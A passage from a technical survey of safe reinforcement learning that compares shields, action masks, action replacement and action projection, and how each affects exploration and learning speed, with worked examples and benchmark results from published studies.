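where Δ is the slack during exploration. Total costs and rewards per episode lie between 0 and 1. If ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.1, the bracket contains 10,000 + 100, so the term for the baseline adds only 1%. But if Δ is also 0.1, dividing by Δ² multiplies the whole bound by 100. If the later task has a different constraint, with a slack of 0.1 as well, the bound grows by about another factor of 100.

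The "nearly no additional" in the title therefore refers to how the bound grows with the size of the problem and the accuracy required when the slack is held constant. The formula is an upper bound, so learning with a small slack may take fewer samples than the formula suggests.

The result also depends on the constraint being an average. The proof mixes risky policies with the baseline. Suppose the budget is 0.2, the baseline has an expected cost of 0.1, and a policy that would reveal a lot about the environment has an expected cost of 0.9. The agent can choose at random before each flight, using the informative policy one time in eight, and its expected cost is

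(7/8) × 0.1 + (1/8) × 0.9 = 0.2

The agent could not do this under a hard constraint, because one flight in eight would still be dangerous. The result therefore does not show that a shield or a perfect filter leaves the number of samples unchanged.

### Why a bound does not predict a learning curve

A minimax bound describes the hardest problem in a class, and most tasks are easier. Steier notes that problem-specific bounds can be much smaller when the best policy is clearly better than the alternatives. Minimax bounds also leave out constant factors and usually apply to algorithms that explore systematically, while PPO and SAC explore largely at random.

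Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, measured the gap between theoretical bounds and the number of steps PPO needs in practice. They took 155 deterministic environments from common benchmarks, including Atari games, and mapped every state of each one to calculate the bounds exactly. They then trained PPO for up to 5 million steps. For the first 50 steps of the game Freeway, the worst-case bound is about 10²⁵ training steps, but PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million.

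PPO found the best policy in 95 of the environments. In these, the rank correlation between the worst-case bound and the number of steps PPO needed was only 0.24 (1 would mean that the bound ranked the environments perfectly). The bound typically differed from the number of steps by a factor of 72 billion. A bound based on the number of states and actions, like most of those above, was typically off by a factor of only 20, but its correlation was 0.26, so it ranked the environments hardly any better.

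Another measure, called the effective horizon, had a correlation of 0.81. It is roughly the number of steps ahead an algorithm has to search in full if it then judges each resulting state by acting at random from there. In 104 of the 155 environments, one step was enough, because the action with the best average result under random play was also the best action overall. PPO solved 80 of these 104 environments but only 15 of the other 51. The study covers only environments without randomness, and calculating the effective horizon requires a complete map of the states.

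Laidlaw and colleagues did not study safety layers, but a layer changes what happens when an agent acts at random. Suppose an untrained drone has a 10% chance of crashing at each step, and the first reward is 50 steps away. Only about 0.5% of its flights last that long. Crashed flights are short, so the drone completes 50 steps about once every 1,900 steps of training. With a layer that prevents crashes, it does so once every 50 steps, about 39 times as often. The number of states and actions may be almost the same in both cases, so a bound based on them would miss most of the difference.

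If the chance of a crash is only 1% per step, about 61% of flights without a safety layer last 50 steps, and the layer's advantage shrinks to a factor of 1.3. The difference between Circle and Goal may have a similar cause.

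## Shields and action masks that remove unsafe choices

An action mask prevents crashes during random exploration by removing unsafe actions before the agent chooses. The environment then executes the action the agent picked, so the agent learns from its own decisions. A mask can still speed up or slow down learning, because it changes which states the agent visits and which routes it can take.

### Building a shield

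The mask usually comes from a shield, which a program calculates from a model of the environment before training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted the idea from program verification. They treated safety as a game between the agent and the environment, in which the shield permits only actions after which the agent can stay safe, whichever moves the environment makes within the model.

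One example is a water tank that must hold more than 0 and less than 100 litres. An open valve adds 1 to 2 litres a second, and users draw off up to 1 litre a second. After opening or closing the valve, the controller must leave it in that position for three seconds. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds could add 6 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because users could draw off 3 litres while it is closed.

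Newer shields work with probabilities. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a procedure with five steps:

1. The designer writes a model of the part of the environment that matters for safety. For a drone below a ceiling, that includes altitude and speed but not the parcel's address.
2. The designer states the safety specification, such as "do not enter lava within the next 15 steps".
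3. A program calculates the risk of every action in every state.
4. The designer sets a threshold δ, and the shield permits an action if its risk is at most δ.
5. During training, the program looks up the current state and passes the list of permitted actions to the learning algorithm as a mask.

The risk of an action assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p(s′)

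P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and p(s′) is the probability of a later violation from s′ under the policy that minimizes it. If no action meets the threshold, the shield permits only the least risky actions.

To find p, the program first sets it to 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. It then repeatedly replaces each safe state's value with the lowest risk among its actions, which spreads the risk backward from the unsafe states. Stopping early underestimates the risk, so *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) uses a version that also calculates an upper bound on the risk.

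Some shields instead estimate the model during training, which creates a trade-off between safety and exploration, according to *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### Putting the mask into the update

A policy network usually gives each action a score l and converts the scores into probabilities. With a mask, the probability of a permitted action becomes

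π′(a | s) = exp(l_a) / Σ exp(l_b)

where the sum covers only the permitted actions b. Blocked actions have probability zero. This is the same as dividing each permitted action's original probability by the total probability of all permitted actions.

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four equally likely actions. Blocking the third raises the probability of each of the others from 0.25 to 0.33. If the agent then takes the first action and receives a return of 1, the update changes the four scores in the proportions 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33, so the blocked action's score stays the same. Without the mask, the proportions would be 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25.

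"A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms" proves that the gradient computed with masking is the correct policy gradient for the masked policy. Masking replaces the score of each blocked action with a large negative constant and leaves the other scores unchanged. Both operations are differentiable, so the standard policy gradient theorem still applies.

Q-learning needs the mask in its target as well as in the choice of action:

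r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over the permitted actions in s′

Suppose every step gives a reward of −1, the best permitted action in the next state is worth −20, and a blocked action still has its initial estimate of 0. With γ = 0.99, the correct target is −1 − 19.8 = −20.8. If the maximum included the blocked action, the target would be −1. The agent would never try the blocked action, so it would never correct that estimate and would learn to prefer states next to danger.

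### A corridor between two strips of lava

Suppose an agent has to walk ten moves along a corridor with lava on both sides, and the only reward is at the far end. It can move forward, back, left or right. Moving back at the start leaves it in place, and moving left or right always lands it in the lava and ends the episode.

An agent that chooses at random dies on half its steps, so its episodes last two steps on average. Let f(i) be its chance of reaching the end from position i. Then

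f(i) = ¼ f(i + 1) + ¼ f(i − 1)

At the start, f(0) = ¼ f(1) + ¼ f(0), so f(1) = 3f(0). Repeating the calculation gives f(2) = 11f(0), f(3) = 41f(0) and eventually f(10) = 413,403f(0). Because f(10) is 1, the agent first reaches the end after about 413,000 episodes on average, or 827,000 steps.

A mask leaves the agent only two actions, forward and back, each with probability ½. From position i, it takes an average of 2(i + 1) steps to reach the next position. Crossing the whole corridor therefore takes an average of 2 + 4 + … + 20 = 110 steps, about 7,500 times fewer than without the mask.

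That comparison overstates what a mask saves, because a learning agent doesn't keep choosing at random after it has died. Suppose the agent never repeats a fatal move in the same position. There are ten positions with two fatal moves each, so it can die at most 20 times and needs at most 21 episodes. Each episode lasts at most 110 steps on average, so the agent needs at most 2,310 steps on average, and the mask is at most 21 times faster. An agent that learned from one death that left is fatal everywhere, and from another that right is too, would need at most 330 steps on average.

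In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) object that a method by Shperberg, Liu and Stone requires the agent to take catastrophic actions before it can learn from them. Twenty agent deaths are a minor problem in a simulator but a serious one with physical robots.

The mask also keeps some of its advantage if the agent continues to explore. An agent without a mask that has learned the correct actions but still chooses at random on a tenth of its steps has a 5% chance of dying at each step, so it survives ten steps only about 60% of the time.

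### Faster learning when rewards are rare

Huang and Ontañón tested masks in a simple strategy game in which the agent had to harvest resources. Each action began with a choice of map square, but usually only two squares held a unit the agent could command. They trained PPO agents for 500,000 steps with four seeds. For some agents, a mask limited the choice of squares, while others received one of four penalties, from 0 to −1, for invalid actions.

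| Map | Chance that a random square is valid | Steps to solve with the mask | Steps to solve with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 12.5% | 43,000 | 72,000 |
| 10 × 10 | 2.0% | 56,000 | Not solved |
| 16 × 16 | 0.8% | 57,000 | Not solved |
| 24 × 24 | 0.3% | 92,000 | Not solved |

On the larger maps, penalised agents hardly ever earned a reward, so they learned to avoid invalid actions without learning to harvest. The mask also had to be applied during the update. On the largest map, agents that chose actions from the masked probabilities but updated with the unmasked ones needed about 246,000 steps, compared with 92,000 for agents that used the masked probabilities for both.

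Invalid actions in this game only waste a step, whereas unsafe actions often end the episode. Carr and colleagues studied unsafe actions in six grid tasks where the agent cannot observe its exact state. In one task, Obstacle, the agent crosses a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started or how far each move takes it. The shield tracks every state the agent could be in and permits only actions after which the agent can still avoid the traps and reach the exit. To build the shield, the researchers needed to know which transitions were possible but not their probabilities.

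A random agent in Obstacle crashed after about 12 steps without the shield and reached the exit after about 47 steps with it. About 95% of unshielded episodes failed, so one success took roughly 20 episodes, or 240 steps. The shield therefore cut the episodes needed per success about twentyfold, but the steps only about fivefold. The difference matters because Carr and colleagues trained their main algorithm, REINFORCE, for 5,000 episodes and plotted its performance against episodes. The shield also helped algorithms trained for a fixed 100,000 steps, although deep Q-learning still struggled to find the best policy.

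Extra information alone does not explain the gain. In Obstacle, a shielded agent with ordinary observations learned much better than an unshielded one whose inputs also included the possible states and the mask. But the shield contained some knowledge of the task as well as of the dangers. Besides preventing crashes, it blocked harmless dead ends from which the agent could never reach its goal.

The researchers also removed the shield from some agents after 1,000 episodes and continued training. They either switched it off suddenly or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. These are the numbers of violations, averaged across the six tasks, with at most one per episode:

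| Shield | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |

Agents that lost their shield kept earning more than agents that had never had one, and those whose shield faded out did about as well as permanently shielded agents. In Snake, removing the shield had the opposite effect. One likely reason is that the Snake agents went straight from training to the test, while the agents here had thousands of episodes to adapt. The agents here had also already found a reward that unshielded agents rarely reached.

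Pranger and Könighofer reported faster learning with shields in two tasks built with MiniGrid, a library of small grid worlds. In one, the agent crossed slippery tiles beside lava, and in the other it had to avoid a patrolling opponent. The agent gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 point for falling into the lava or being caught. They trained PPO five times with each shield and five times without one.

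On the slippery tiles, agents with shield thresholds of 1% and 0.1% earned high rewards early in training and committed few violations. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava. With the opponent, a shield with a threshold of zero helped the agent learn quickly, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid capture reliably. The opponent followed a fixed route, but the shield allowed for any move the opponent could make, so even a cautious shield can speed up learning.

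The baseline did lose points for its violations. But as in Snake, the shielded agents' curves include the shield's direct effect, and the study has no results for agents trained without a shield but tested with one.

### Slower learning when the safe route is longer

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found that shielding slowed PPO in all six of their tasks. The slowdown was slight in four but large in the two versions of Bridge Crossing, where unshielded PPO converged almost immediately.

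Their shield limits the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. It gives the agent a risk allowance, which becomes part of the state. The agent decides how to divide this allowance among the next states. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, an agent with a 5% allowance could assign 8% to one and 2% to the other. The average must not exceed the current allowance, and no state can receive less than its lowest achievable risk. The allowance prevents small risks from adding up beyond the limit, but it also enlarges the set of states and actions, which the researchers say may slow learning.

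In Bridge Crossing, lava lies between the agent and its goal on a 20-by-20 grid. Each move has a 4% chance of going in an unintended direction, and the shielded agent may enter the lava in at most 1% of episodes. Unshielded PPO learned to go straight ahead because its reward didn't discourage the dangerous route. The shielded agent had to find a bridge in one version and a path around the lava in the other.

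Exploration time can grow faster than the length of the route. In the corridor, masked random exploration takes n(n + 1) steps on average for a route of n moves, so a route of 20 moves takes an average of 420 steps, nearly four times as many as a route of ten.

The unshielded agent also had an easier problem, because it did not have to respect the safety limit. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared their method with two algorithms that did, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian (a version of PPO with a penalty whose weight adjusts during training). The shielded agent performed significantly better than both in all six tasks. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian seemed to learn the constraint, but neither optimised the reward in every task.

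The same shield therefore slowed learning compared with an agent that could ignore the lava, but helped compared with agents that had to learn to avoid it. The shield also had an exact model of the dangers, which the other two algorithms lacked.

### Masks for continuous actions

A drone that can choose any altitude change between −5 and +5 metres has infinitely many actions, so a program cannot list the permitted ones. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) presents three masks for continuous actions. All three require the set of permitted actions to be convex, meaning any action between two permitted ones is also permitted.

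The ray mask squeezes the full range of actions into the permitted set. If c is the centre of that set, a proposal a becomes

a′ = c + (d_safe / d_all)(a − c)

Both distances are measured from c in the direction of a, one to the edge of the permitted set and the other to the edge of the full range. For the drone at 48 metres, the permitted range is −5 to +2 and its centre is −1.5. A proposal of +5 becomes +2, +4 becomes about +1.5, and +3 becomes about +0.9. Because these proposals still lead to different actions, the ray mask avoids the action aliasing that projection causes. It also changes some safe proposals, but the agent can still reach every permitted action by adjusting its proposal.

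With the generator mask, the agent chooses coordinates within the permitted set. The drone agent would choose a number β between −1 and 1, and the drone would execute −1.5 + 3.5β. The distributional mask is closest to the discrete version because it removes the probability outside the permitted set and scales up the rest.

Stolz and colleagues trained PPO agents with ten seeds for each method. They compared the masks with ordinary PPO and with random action replacement. These are the average returns after training:

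| | Seeker | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted share of actions | 70% | 28% | 25% | 8% |
| Ordinary PPO | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1.2 |
| Replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | Not tested |

In Seeker, where an agent had to reach a goal behind an obstacle, PPO with any of the three masks converged much faster than ordinary PPO. The same was true on the quadrotor tasks, where ordinary PPO learned slowly or not at all. Replacement's final performance was about the same as that of the masks on the quadrotor tasks, but far worse in Seeker and Walker.

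The large gap in Walker arises mostly because episodes ended at the first violation of the constraint, a limit on the power of a walking robot's joints. More than 92% of possible actions exceeded the limit, so ordinary PPO had little chance to practise walking, a problem the ray mask removed. Without the limit, ordinary PPO did slightly better than the ray mask, though it almost always used actions the limit would have forbidden.

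In Walker, the generator mask multiplied computing time by 1.6 and the ray mask by 2.7. The distributional mask was about 170 times slower than ordinary PPO, so the researchers left it out. They treated that mask's scaling factor as a constant in the policy update, a shortcut similar to updating a discrete policy with the unmasked probabilities.

The shortcut can push the policy the wrong way. Suppose the drone's proposals follow a bell curve with a mean of +4 and a standard deviation of 1. The mask allows only actions up to +2, and an action close to +2 turns out well. The shortcut gives a gradient of about −2, which moves the mean down towards +2. The correct gradient is about +0.4, because a higher mean makes actions near +2 more likely among the permitted ones.

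Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025), in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, replaced the shortcut with more accurate estimates, which significantly improved performance on three benchmark tasks. They also adapted the method to SAC and to permitted sets with gaps, and made drawing actions faster.

*CAMEL* (2025) uses a continuous mask based on a large language model's rough bounds on useful actions. The agent trains with the mask only part of the time so that it doesn't rely too much on poor bounds. Such a mask can guide exploration, but it cannot guarantee safety.

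### When a shield is too cautious

A small change in the threshold can determine whether the agent can reach its goal. Suppose the agent has a 0.1% chance of slipping into the lava on each forward or backward move in the lava corridor, and waiting at the start is safe. The riskiest move is the fifth step forward, which takes the agent to the middle. It then needs five more moves to reach safety at either end, so the total risk over these six moves is about 0.6%.

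With a threshold of 0.5%, the shield blocks that move, and the agent never receives the reward however long it trains. With a threshold of 0.6%, the shield allows every move along the corridor. The total risk of the direct walk is then about 1%, which is above the threshold because the threshold applies to each decision separately.

A shield can also make an agent too cautious to reach its goal in a short episode. In Refuel, a task used by Carr and colleagues, a rover with uncertain movements and a limited battery had to cross a grid. The shield made it turn back to recharge whenever it might otherwise run out of power. In very short episodes, unshielded agents often took the risk and reached the goal in under 13 steps, while shielded agents never reached it. The disadvantage faded with longer episodes.

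*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an earlier method for uncertain models as safe but overly conservative. The paper's own shield blocks as little as the uncertainty allows, so the agent can approach the best reward as the model improves.

### What decides the direction

A mask is most likely to speed up learning when unsafe actions often end an episode before the agent finds a reward. It helps little if the agent can quickly learn to avoid those actions by itself. When Carr and colleagues let the agent observe the full state, REINFORCE learned the best policy quickly in all six tasks, even without a shield.

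The mask also has to block actions that would otherwise disrupt learning. In Evade, where the agent had to escape from a faster robot, the shield often blocked nothing, the collisions it did prevent were unlikely anyway, and it improved learning only slightly. In the original shielding study, agents learned faster with a shield in two grid worlds, a driving task, and the water tank. But in the Atari game Seaquest, a shield that controlled when a submarine could surface made no difference to performance.

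Even with a useful shield, an agent may rarely reach a reward. A random agent in Evade reached the exit in about 1% of episodes without the shield and 8% with it. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) notes that shields help with sparse rewards by making episodes longer, but do not guarantee that the agent will reach the goal within a given number of steps.

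A mask is likely to slow learning if it forces the agent onto a longer route or requires it to track extra information, such as a risk allowance. The apparent size of the slowdown then depends on whether the unmasked agent is penalized for taking the unsafe route.

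## Replacing unsafe actions and what the learner records

Action replacement only checks the action the agent proposed, so unlike masking, it doesn't need a list of every permitted action or a learning algorithm that can use one. Krasowski and colleagues note that when there is too little time to work out all the safe actions, a single backup action may be the only feasible option. But the executed action can differ from the proposed one, so the designer has to decide which one the agent learns from.

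### Backup controllers and random safe actions

A fixed backup, such as hovering, and a random draw from the permitted actions lead to different exploration.

Consider again the drone at 48 metres, which may change its altitude by −5 to +2 metres. An untrained agent that proposes every change from −5 to +5 with equal probability makes an unsafe proposal 30% of the time. If the backup is to hover, the drone hovers on those steps and tries the other permitted actions no more often than before. Random replacement spreads the same steps evenly over the permitted range. If p is the chance of an unsafe proposal and V is the size of the permitted range, the probability density of executing a permitted action a becomes

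π(a | s) + p / V

where π(a | s) is the density with which the agent proposes it. Here that is 0.1 + 0.3/7, or about 0.143 per metre, the same as with a mask.

The methods give different results once the agent prefers some actions to others. Suppose 90% of its proposals are above +2 and the rest are just below. A mask would scale up the probabilities of the remaining 10%, so the drone would nearly always climb by almost 2 metres. With random replacement, 90% of its actions would be random, and with the backup it would hover 90% of the time. Krasowski and colleagues therefore describe random replacement as encouraging exploration but discouraging the agent from using what it has learned.

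Other replacement rules stay closer to the agent's choice. In the original shielding study, the agent could rank several actions, and the shield executed the highest-ranked safe one. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses Q-learning, whose value estimates already rank the actions.

How often a backup acts depends on the risk the designer allows. Goodall and Belardinelli's *RECREG* (2026) allows the agent's action only if the risk of a later violation is below a threshold, assuming the backup policy takes over from the next step. The thresholds for all steps add up to no more than the overall limit, which stops small risks from accumulating past it. A 1% limit over 200 steps could therefore allow only 0.005% per step, which may cause many interventions.

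Some backups also keep control for a long time. In *SafeExplorer*, a recovery controller takes over whenever a simulated walking robot leaves a set of safe postures, and steers it back towards standing upright. On the Ant robot, it kept control for 159 steps on average. Those steps count towards the training budget, although the agent chose none of the actions.

### Four ways to record one step

Suppose an agent proposes an action of 0.9, the safety layer executes 0.6 instead, and the reward is 1. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record this step. All four include the same next state, the one that followed the executed action.

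The table shows each record and its effect on two Q-learning estimates. Both estimates start at 0, the step size η is 0.5, the penalty is 0.5, and the episode ends after this step.

| Method | Recorded action and reward | New Q(0.9) | New Q(0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 0.9, reward 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Proposed action with penalty | 0.9, reward 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Executed action | 0.6, reward 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
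| Both | 0.9, reward 0.5; and 0.6, reward 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

If the agent records its proposals and tries both actions many times, both estimates approach 1. These estimates are correct for the filtered environment, where the two proposals have the same result, but they give the agent no reason to stop proposing 0.9. With the penalty, the estimate for 0.9 approaches 0.5, so the agent learns to prefer 0.6.

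If the agent records only executed actions, its value estimate for the action 0.9 never changes. That is harmless here because the estimate started at 0. If it had started at 2, the agent would have kept proposing 0.9 and would have had no data to correct the mistake. A neural network estimates the value of an untried action from similar actions, and that estimate can also be too high.

Recording both actions avoids this problem because the penalised record lowers the estimate for 0.9. It also provides two updates from each environment step, although the agent still observes only one outcome.

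### Why the learning algorithm matters

An off-policy algorithm such as Q-learning estimates what follows an action, whether the learner or the safety layer chose it. Suppose the learner proposes 0.9, the layer replaces it with 0.6, and the reward is 1. A record of the executed action, 0.6, describes the original environment and stays correct even if the designer changes or removes the layer. If the learner instead records its proposal, 0.9, that record is correct only while the layer turns 0.9 into 0.6, so old proposals in the replay buffer can become misleading if the layer changes during training.

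Bista recommends estimating values from executed actions. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) trains SAC agents with a fallback action but stores the proposed action in the replay buffer. This is also consistent if the safety layer stays the same, because the agent then learns the values of proposed actions in the filtered environment.

An on-policy algorithm is more restrictive. It raises the scores of actions that did better than average and lowers the scores of those that did worse, on the assumption that its current policy chose them. Suppose the agent can propose 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9, and the layer replaces 0.9 with 0.6. Executing 0.3 earns a reward of 3, and executing 0.6 earns 1. With the probabilities below, the average reward is 2, so an executed 0.3 is 1 above average and an executed 0.6 is 1 below. The average changes to the scores are in these proportions:

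| Action | Chance of proposal | Change when recording proposals | Change when recording executed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50% | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.6 | 10% | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 40% | −0.4 | 0 |

Proposing 0.9 led to four-fifths of the below-average steps. But if the agent records executed actions, the score for 0.9 stays the same, while the score for 0.6, which the agent rarely proposed, falls sharply.

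Importance sampling, the usual correction for data from another policy, multiplies each step's contribution by the ratio of the action's probability under the agent's policy to its probability under the policy that chose it. *SafeExplorer* explains that this fails for many backup controllers because they always give the same action in a given state. Such a controller has no probability density over continuous actions, so the ratio is undefined.

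*SafeExplorer* instead leaves the backup's steps out of the policy update, but still counts what happened during them when evaluating the agent's earlier actions. The paper proves that this gives the correct gradient for the agent and backup working together, provided when the backup takes over depends only on the state. The rule "take control above 47 metres" meets this condition, but "override any climb that would breach the ceiling" does not, because the agent's policy affects how often the layer intervenes. In the example above, leaving out the overridden steps would discard the evidence that proposing 0.9 leads to a low reward.

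### Advice on overwriting actions

According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, simply overwriting unsafe actions can harm learning because it may slow exploration and can break the link between an action and its reward.

The article suggests replacing an unsafe action with a similar one, or with the second-best action if the algorithm ranks its options, to help exploration. It also recommends attributing the reward to the action the shield chose, to restore the link between action and reward. This requires recording the executed action, which suits Q-learning or SAC but causes the problem shown above in PPO. The article's demonstrations used PPO with masks, so they tested neither remedy.

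### The first benchmark of all three methods

Krasowski and colleagues were the first to compare replacement, projection and masking on the same control tasks. The agent had to balance a pendulum in one task and hold a simulated quadrotor steady against random disturbances in the other. The quadrotor could move only in a vertical plane. All three methods used the same set of safe states.

The researchers trained PPO with continuous actions, PPO with discrete actions, deep Q-learning, SAC, and TD3, an off-policy algorithm derived from DDPG. They used ten seeds per configuration, with 60,000 training steps for the pendulum and 200,000 for the quadrotor.

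Agents with a safety layer started with higher rewards and converged about as fast as those without one, or faster. The researchers suggest that having fewer actions to explore may have helped. On the quadrotor, random replacement earned more reward on average than projection or masking. It also intervened much less often than projection, and low intervention rates often went with high rewards. (The rate for masks measured the size of the permitted set, so it is not directly comparable.)

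These learning curves include the layer's direct help, as in the Snake experiment. The final quadrotor tests have the same limitation, because the baselines flew without a layer. The SAC, TD3 and continuous PPO baselines scored between −0.86 and −0.90 (closer to zero is better), with violation rates of 94% to 96%. But the discrete PPO baseline scored −0.11 with no violations, matching the best result for discrete PPO with any layer. The benchmark is therefore only limited evidence that training with a layer made the agents themselves learn faster.

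The ranking of the methods is also dated. The continuous mask could represent the permitted actions only as a box centred within the full range, so it could exclude many safe actions. Stolz and colleagues later developed masks without this restriction. Even the early mask gave the highest reward of any layer with TD3 (−0.16), although it scored only −0.43 with continuous PPO.

### How the recording choices ranked

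On the quadrotor, recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions on average across the five algorithms, for both replacement and projection. With replacement, recording the executed action, alone or together with the proposed one, reduced performance.

The average hides a large difference between algorithms. These are the rewards in the final tests with random replacement, with the share of steps on which the layer intervened in brackets:

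| Algorithm | Proposed | Proposed with penalty | Executed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 (23%) | −0.28 (10%) | −0.43 (86%) | −0.36 (41%) |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 (2%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.42 (82%) | −0.38 (32%) |
| TD3 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.18 (7%) | −0.21 (6%) |
| SAC | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.16 (5%) |

Deep Q-learning scored between −0.05 and −0.07 with all four methods. The choice of method therefore mattered a great deal for PPO but little for the off-policy algorithms. Recording executed actions neither harmed nor clearly helped the off-policy algorithms.

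PPO agents that recorded executed actions kept proposing unsafe actions, and the safety layer overrode them on more than 80% of steps. This fits the worked example, in which the score of the unsafe proposal did not fall. PPO agents that learned from corrected actions also nearly always failed at spacecraft docking.

Krasowski and colleagues report that recording executed actions helped with projection, but in the final tests any benefit was small and limited to off-policy algorithms. Recording them raised TD3's reward from −0.25 to −0.21 but lowered continuous PPO's from −0.31 to −0.44. They recommend recording the proposed action with a penalty where possible, and recording executed actions only with off-policy algorithms. They also warn that other tasks may need a more carefully chosen penalty, and that an agent could learn to avoid the penalty but do worse at its task.

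The choice between random replacement and a backup controller had a less consistent effect. With the penalty, the two methods led to similar rewards for most algorithms, though discrete PPO's reward was higher with random replacement (−0.11 compared with −0.19). Without the penalty, the backup controller intervened on 41% of discrete PPO's steps, compared with 2% for random replacement.

One possible reason is that a backup that keeps a quadrotor safe also largely holds it steady, so the agent loses little by relying on it. A random action is more likely to disturb the flight, which discourages unsafe proposals much as a penalty would. But continuous PPO without a penalty did better with the backup, scoring −0.27 compared with −0.39 for random replacement. Krasowski and colleagues also cite a study of energy management in which a backup outperformed random replacement. The better choice probably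 depends on how well the backup performs the task.

They did not test a backup controller with the learner recording the executed actions, because the backup could choose actions that were unavailable to the discrete agents.

### A newer test with recovery controllers

*SafeExplorer* compares several ways of handling a backup's steps in PPO, with the same backup controller and the same rule for when it takes over. These are the average results on Ant from ten seeds, each trained for 8 million steps:

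| Training | Final reward | Falls during training |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a backup | 259 | 37,600 |
| Backup, proposed action recorded | 76 | 51,987 |
| Backup, proposed action recorded with a penalty of 1 | 70 | 55,202 |
| Full *SafeExplorer* method | 2,698 | 866 |

The full method reached a reward of 2,250 on every seed, while the other three never reached it. The penalty that worked well for Krasowski and colleagues gave no benefit here. One likely reason is that the robot's posture triggered the backup whatever the agent proposed at that moment, so the agent could avoid the penalty only by changing its earlier actions.

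According to the paper, the two methods that record proposals failed because the backup was unreliable. On Ant, the backup returned the robot to a safe posture in 70% to 91% of attempts, compared with 97% to 100% on the other two robots. An agent that relied on the backup kept entering unsafe postures and never learned to avoid them on its own.

The paper's more general claim that recording proposals biases PPO's updates is doubtful in this setting. If the backup's action does not depend on the proposal, the proposal cannot affect the reward. Its contribution to an ordinary policy gradient then averages zero, so recording it would add noise but no bias.

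Leaving out the backup's steps doesn't explain most of the gain on Ant either. The full method also calculates the value of each recovery and trains the agent to imitate the backup's successful recoveries. Without this imitation, no version reached the reward threshold on more than two of the ten seeds. On HalfCheetah, another simulated robot, leaving out the backup's steps without either addition gave the lowest reward of any version, 1,982, and left the agent with little useful data near the edge of the safe region.

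A bad enough backup controller can be worse than none. On a fourth robot, Walker2D, poor backups led to about three times as many falls as PPO without a backup and prevented the agent from learning its task. Training a backup can also cause falls. *SafeExplorer* reduced falls on Ant by a factor of 43, but only by a factor of 2 when falls during the backup's training are included.

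## Projecting unsafe actions onto the safe set

Action projection replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, so it changes the agent's proposal no more than a backup controller or a random safe action would. In the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, random replacement still earned more reward on the quadrotor than projection did. One likely reason is that projection turns many different proposals into the same action at the edge of the safe set, so the agent cannot learn which of them was closest to being safe.

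### Finding the nearest safe action

For a state s and a proposed action a, the layer solves an optimisation problem:

φ(s, a) = the action b that minimises ½ ‖b − a‖², subject to k(s, b) ≤ 0

The double bars denote the distance between the two actions, and the function k is zero or negative for safe actions. If the safe set is convex, there is exactly one nearest safe action. Otherwise there may be several. For example, if a drone's proposed action is to fly straight at a pole, a safe turn to the left and a safe turn to the right could be equally close to that action.

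Designers usually obtain the safe set in one of three ways:

- **A barrier function** h, like the one Yang and colleagues used, limits how quickly the agent may approach the edge of the safe region. A version for discrete steps requires h(s′) ≥ (1 − η)h(s), with η between 0 and 1. For a drone at 48 metres under a 50-metre ceiling, h is the remaining 2 metres. With η = 0.5, at least 1 metre must remain after the next step, so the drone may climb by at most 1 metre.
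- **Predictive control** searches for a safe sequence of future actions, as the quadrotor filter of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did. An action is safe if the search can find a safe continuation.
- **A robust invariant set** is controlled-invariant, like the set Ω* in the perfect filter theorem, for every disturbance within a known limit. It may be smaller than Ω*, and an action is safe if it is certain to keep the system inside.

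*FAITH* (2026) notes that projection is a perfect filter if the layer projects onto exactly the set of actions that allow the agent to stay safe forever. Such a filter does not change the highest return the agent can achieve safely, by the theorem of Oh and colleagues.

### A linear layer that looks one step ahead

An earlier method for robot arms solved the full optimisation problem inside the policy network, using constraints that engineers had written by hand. Dalal and colleagues replaced this with a simple formula and learned the constraints from data. They assumed that an action changes a safety measurement c, such as altitude, roughly in proportion to its size:

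c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a

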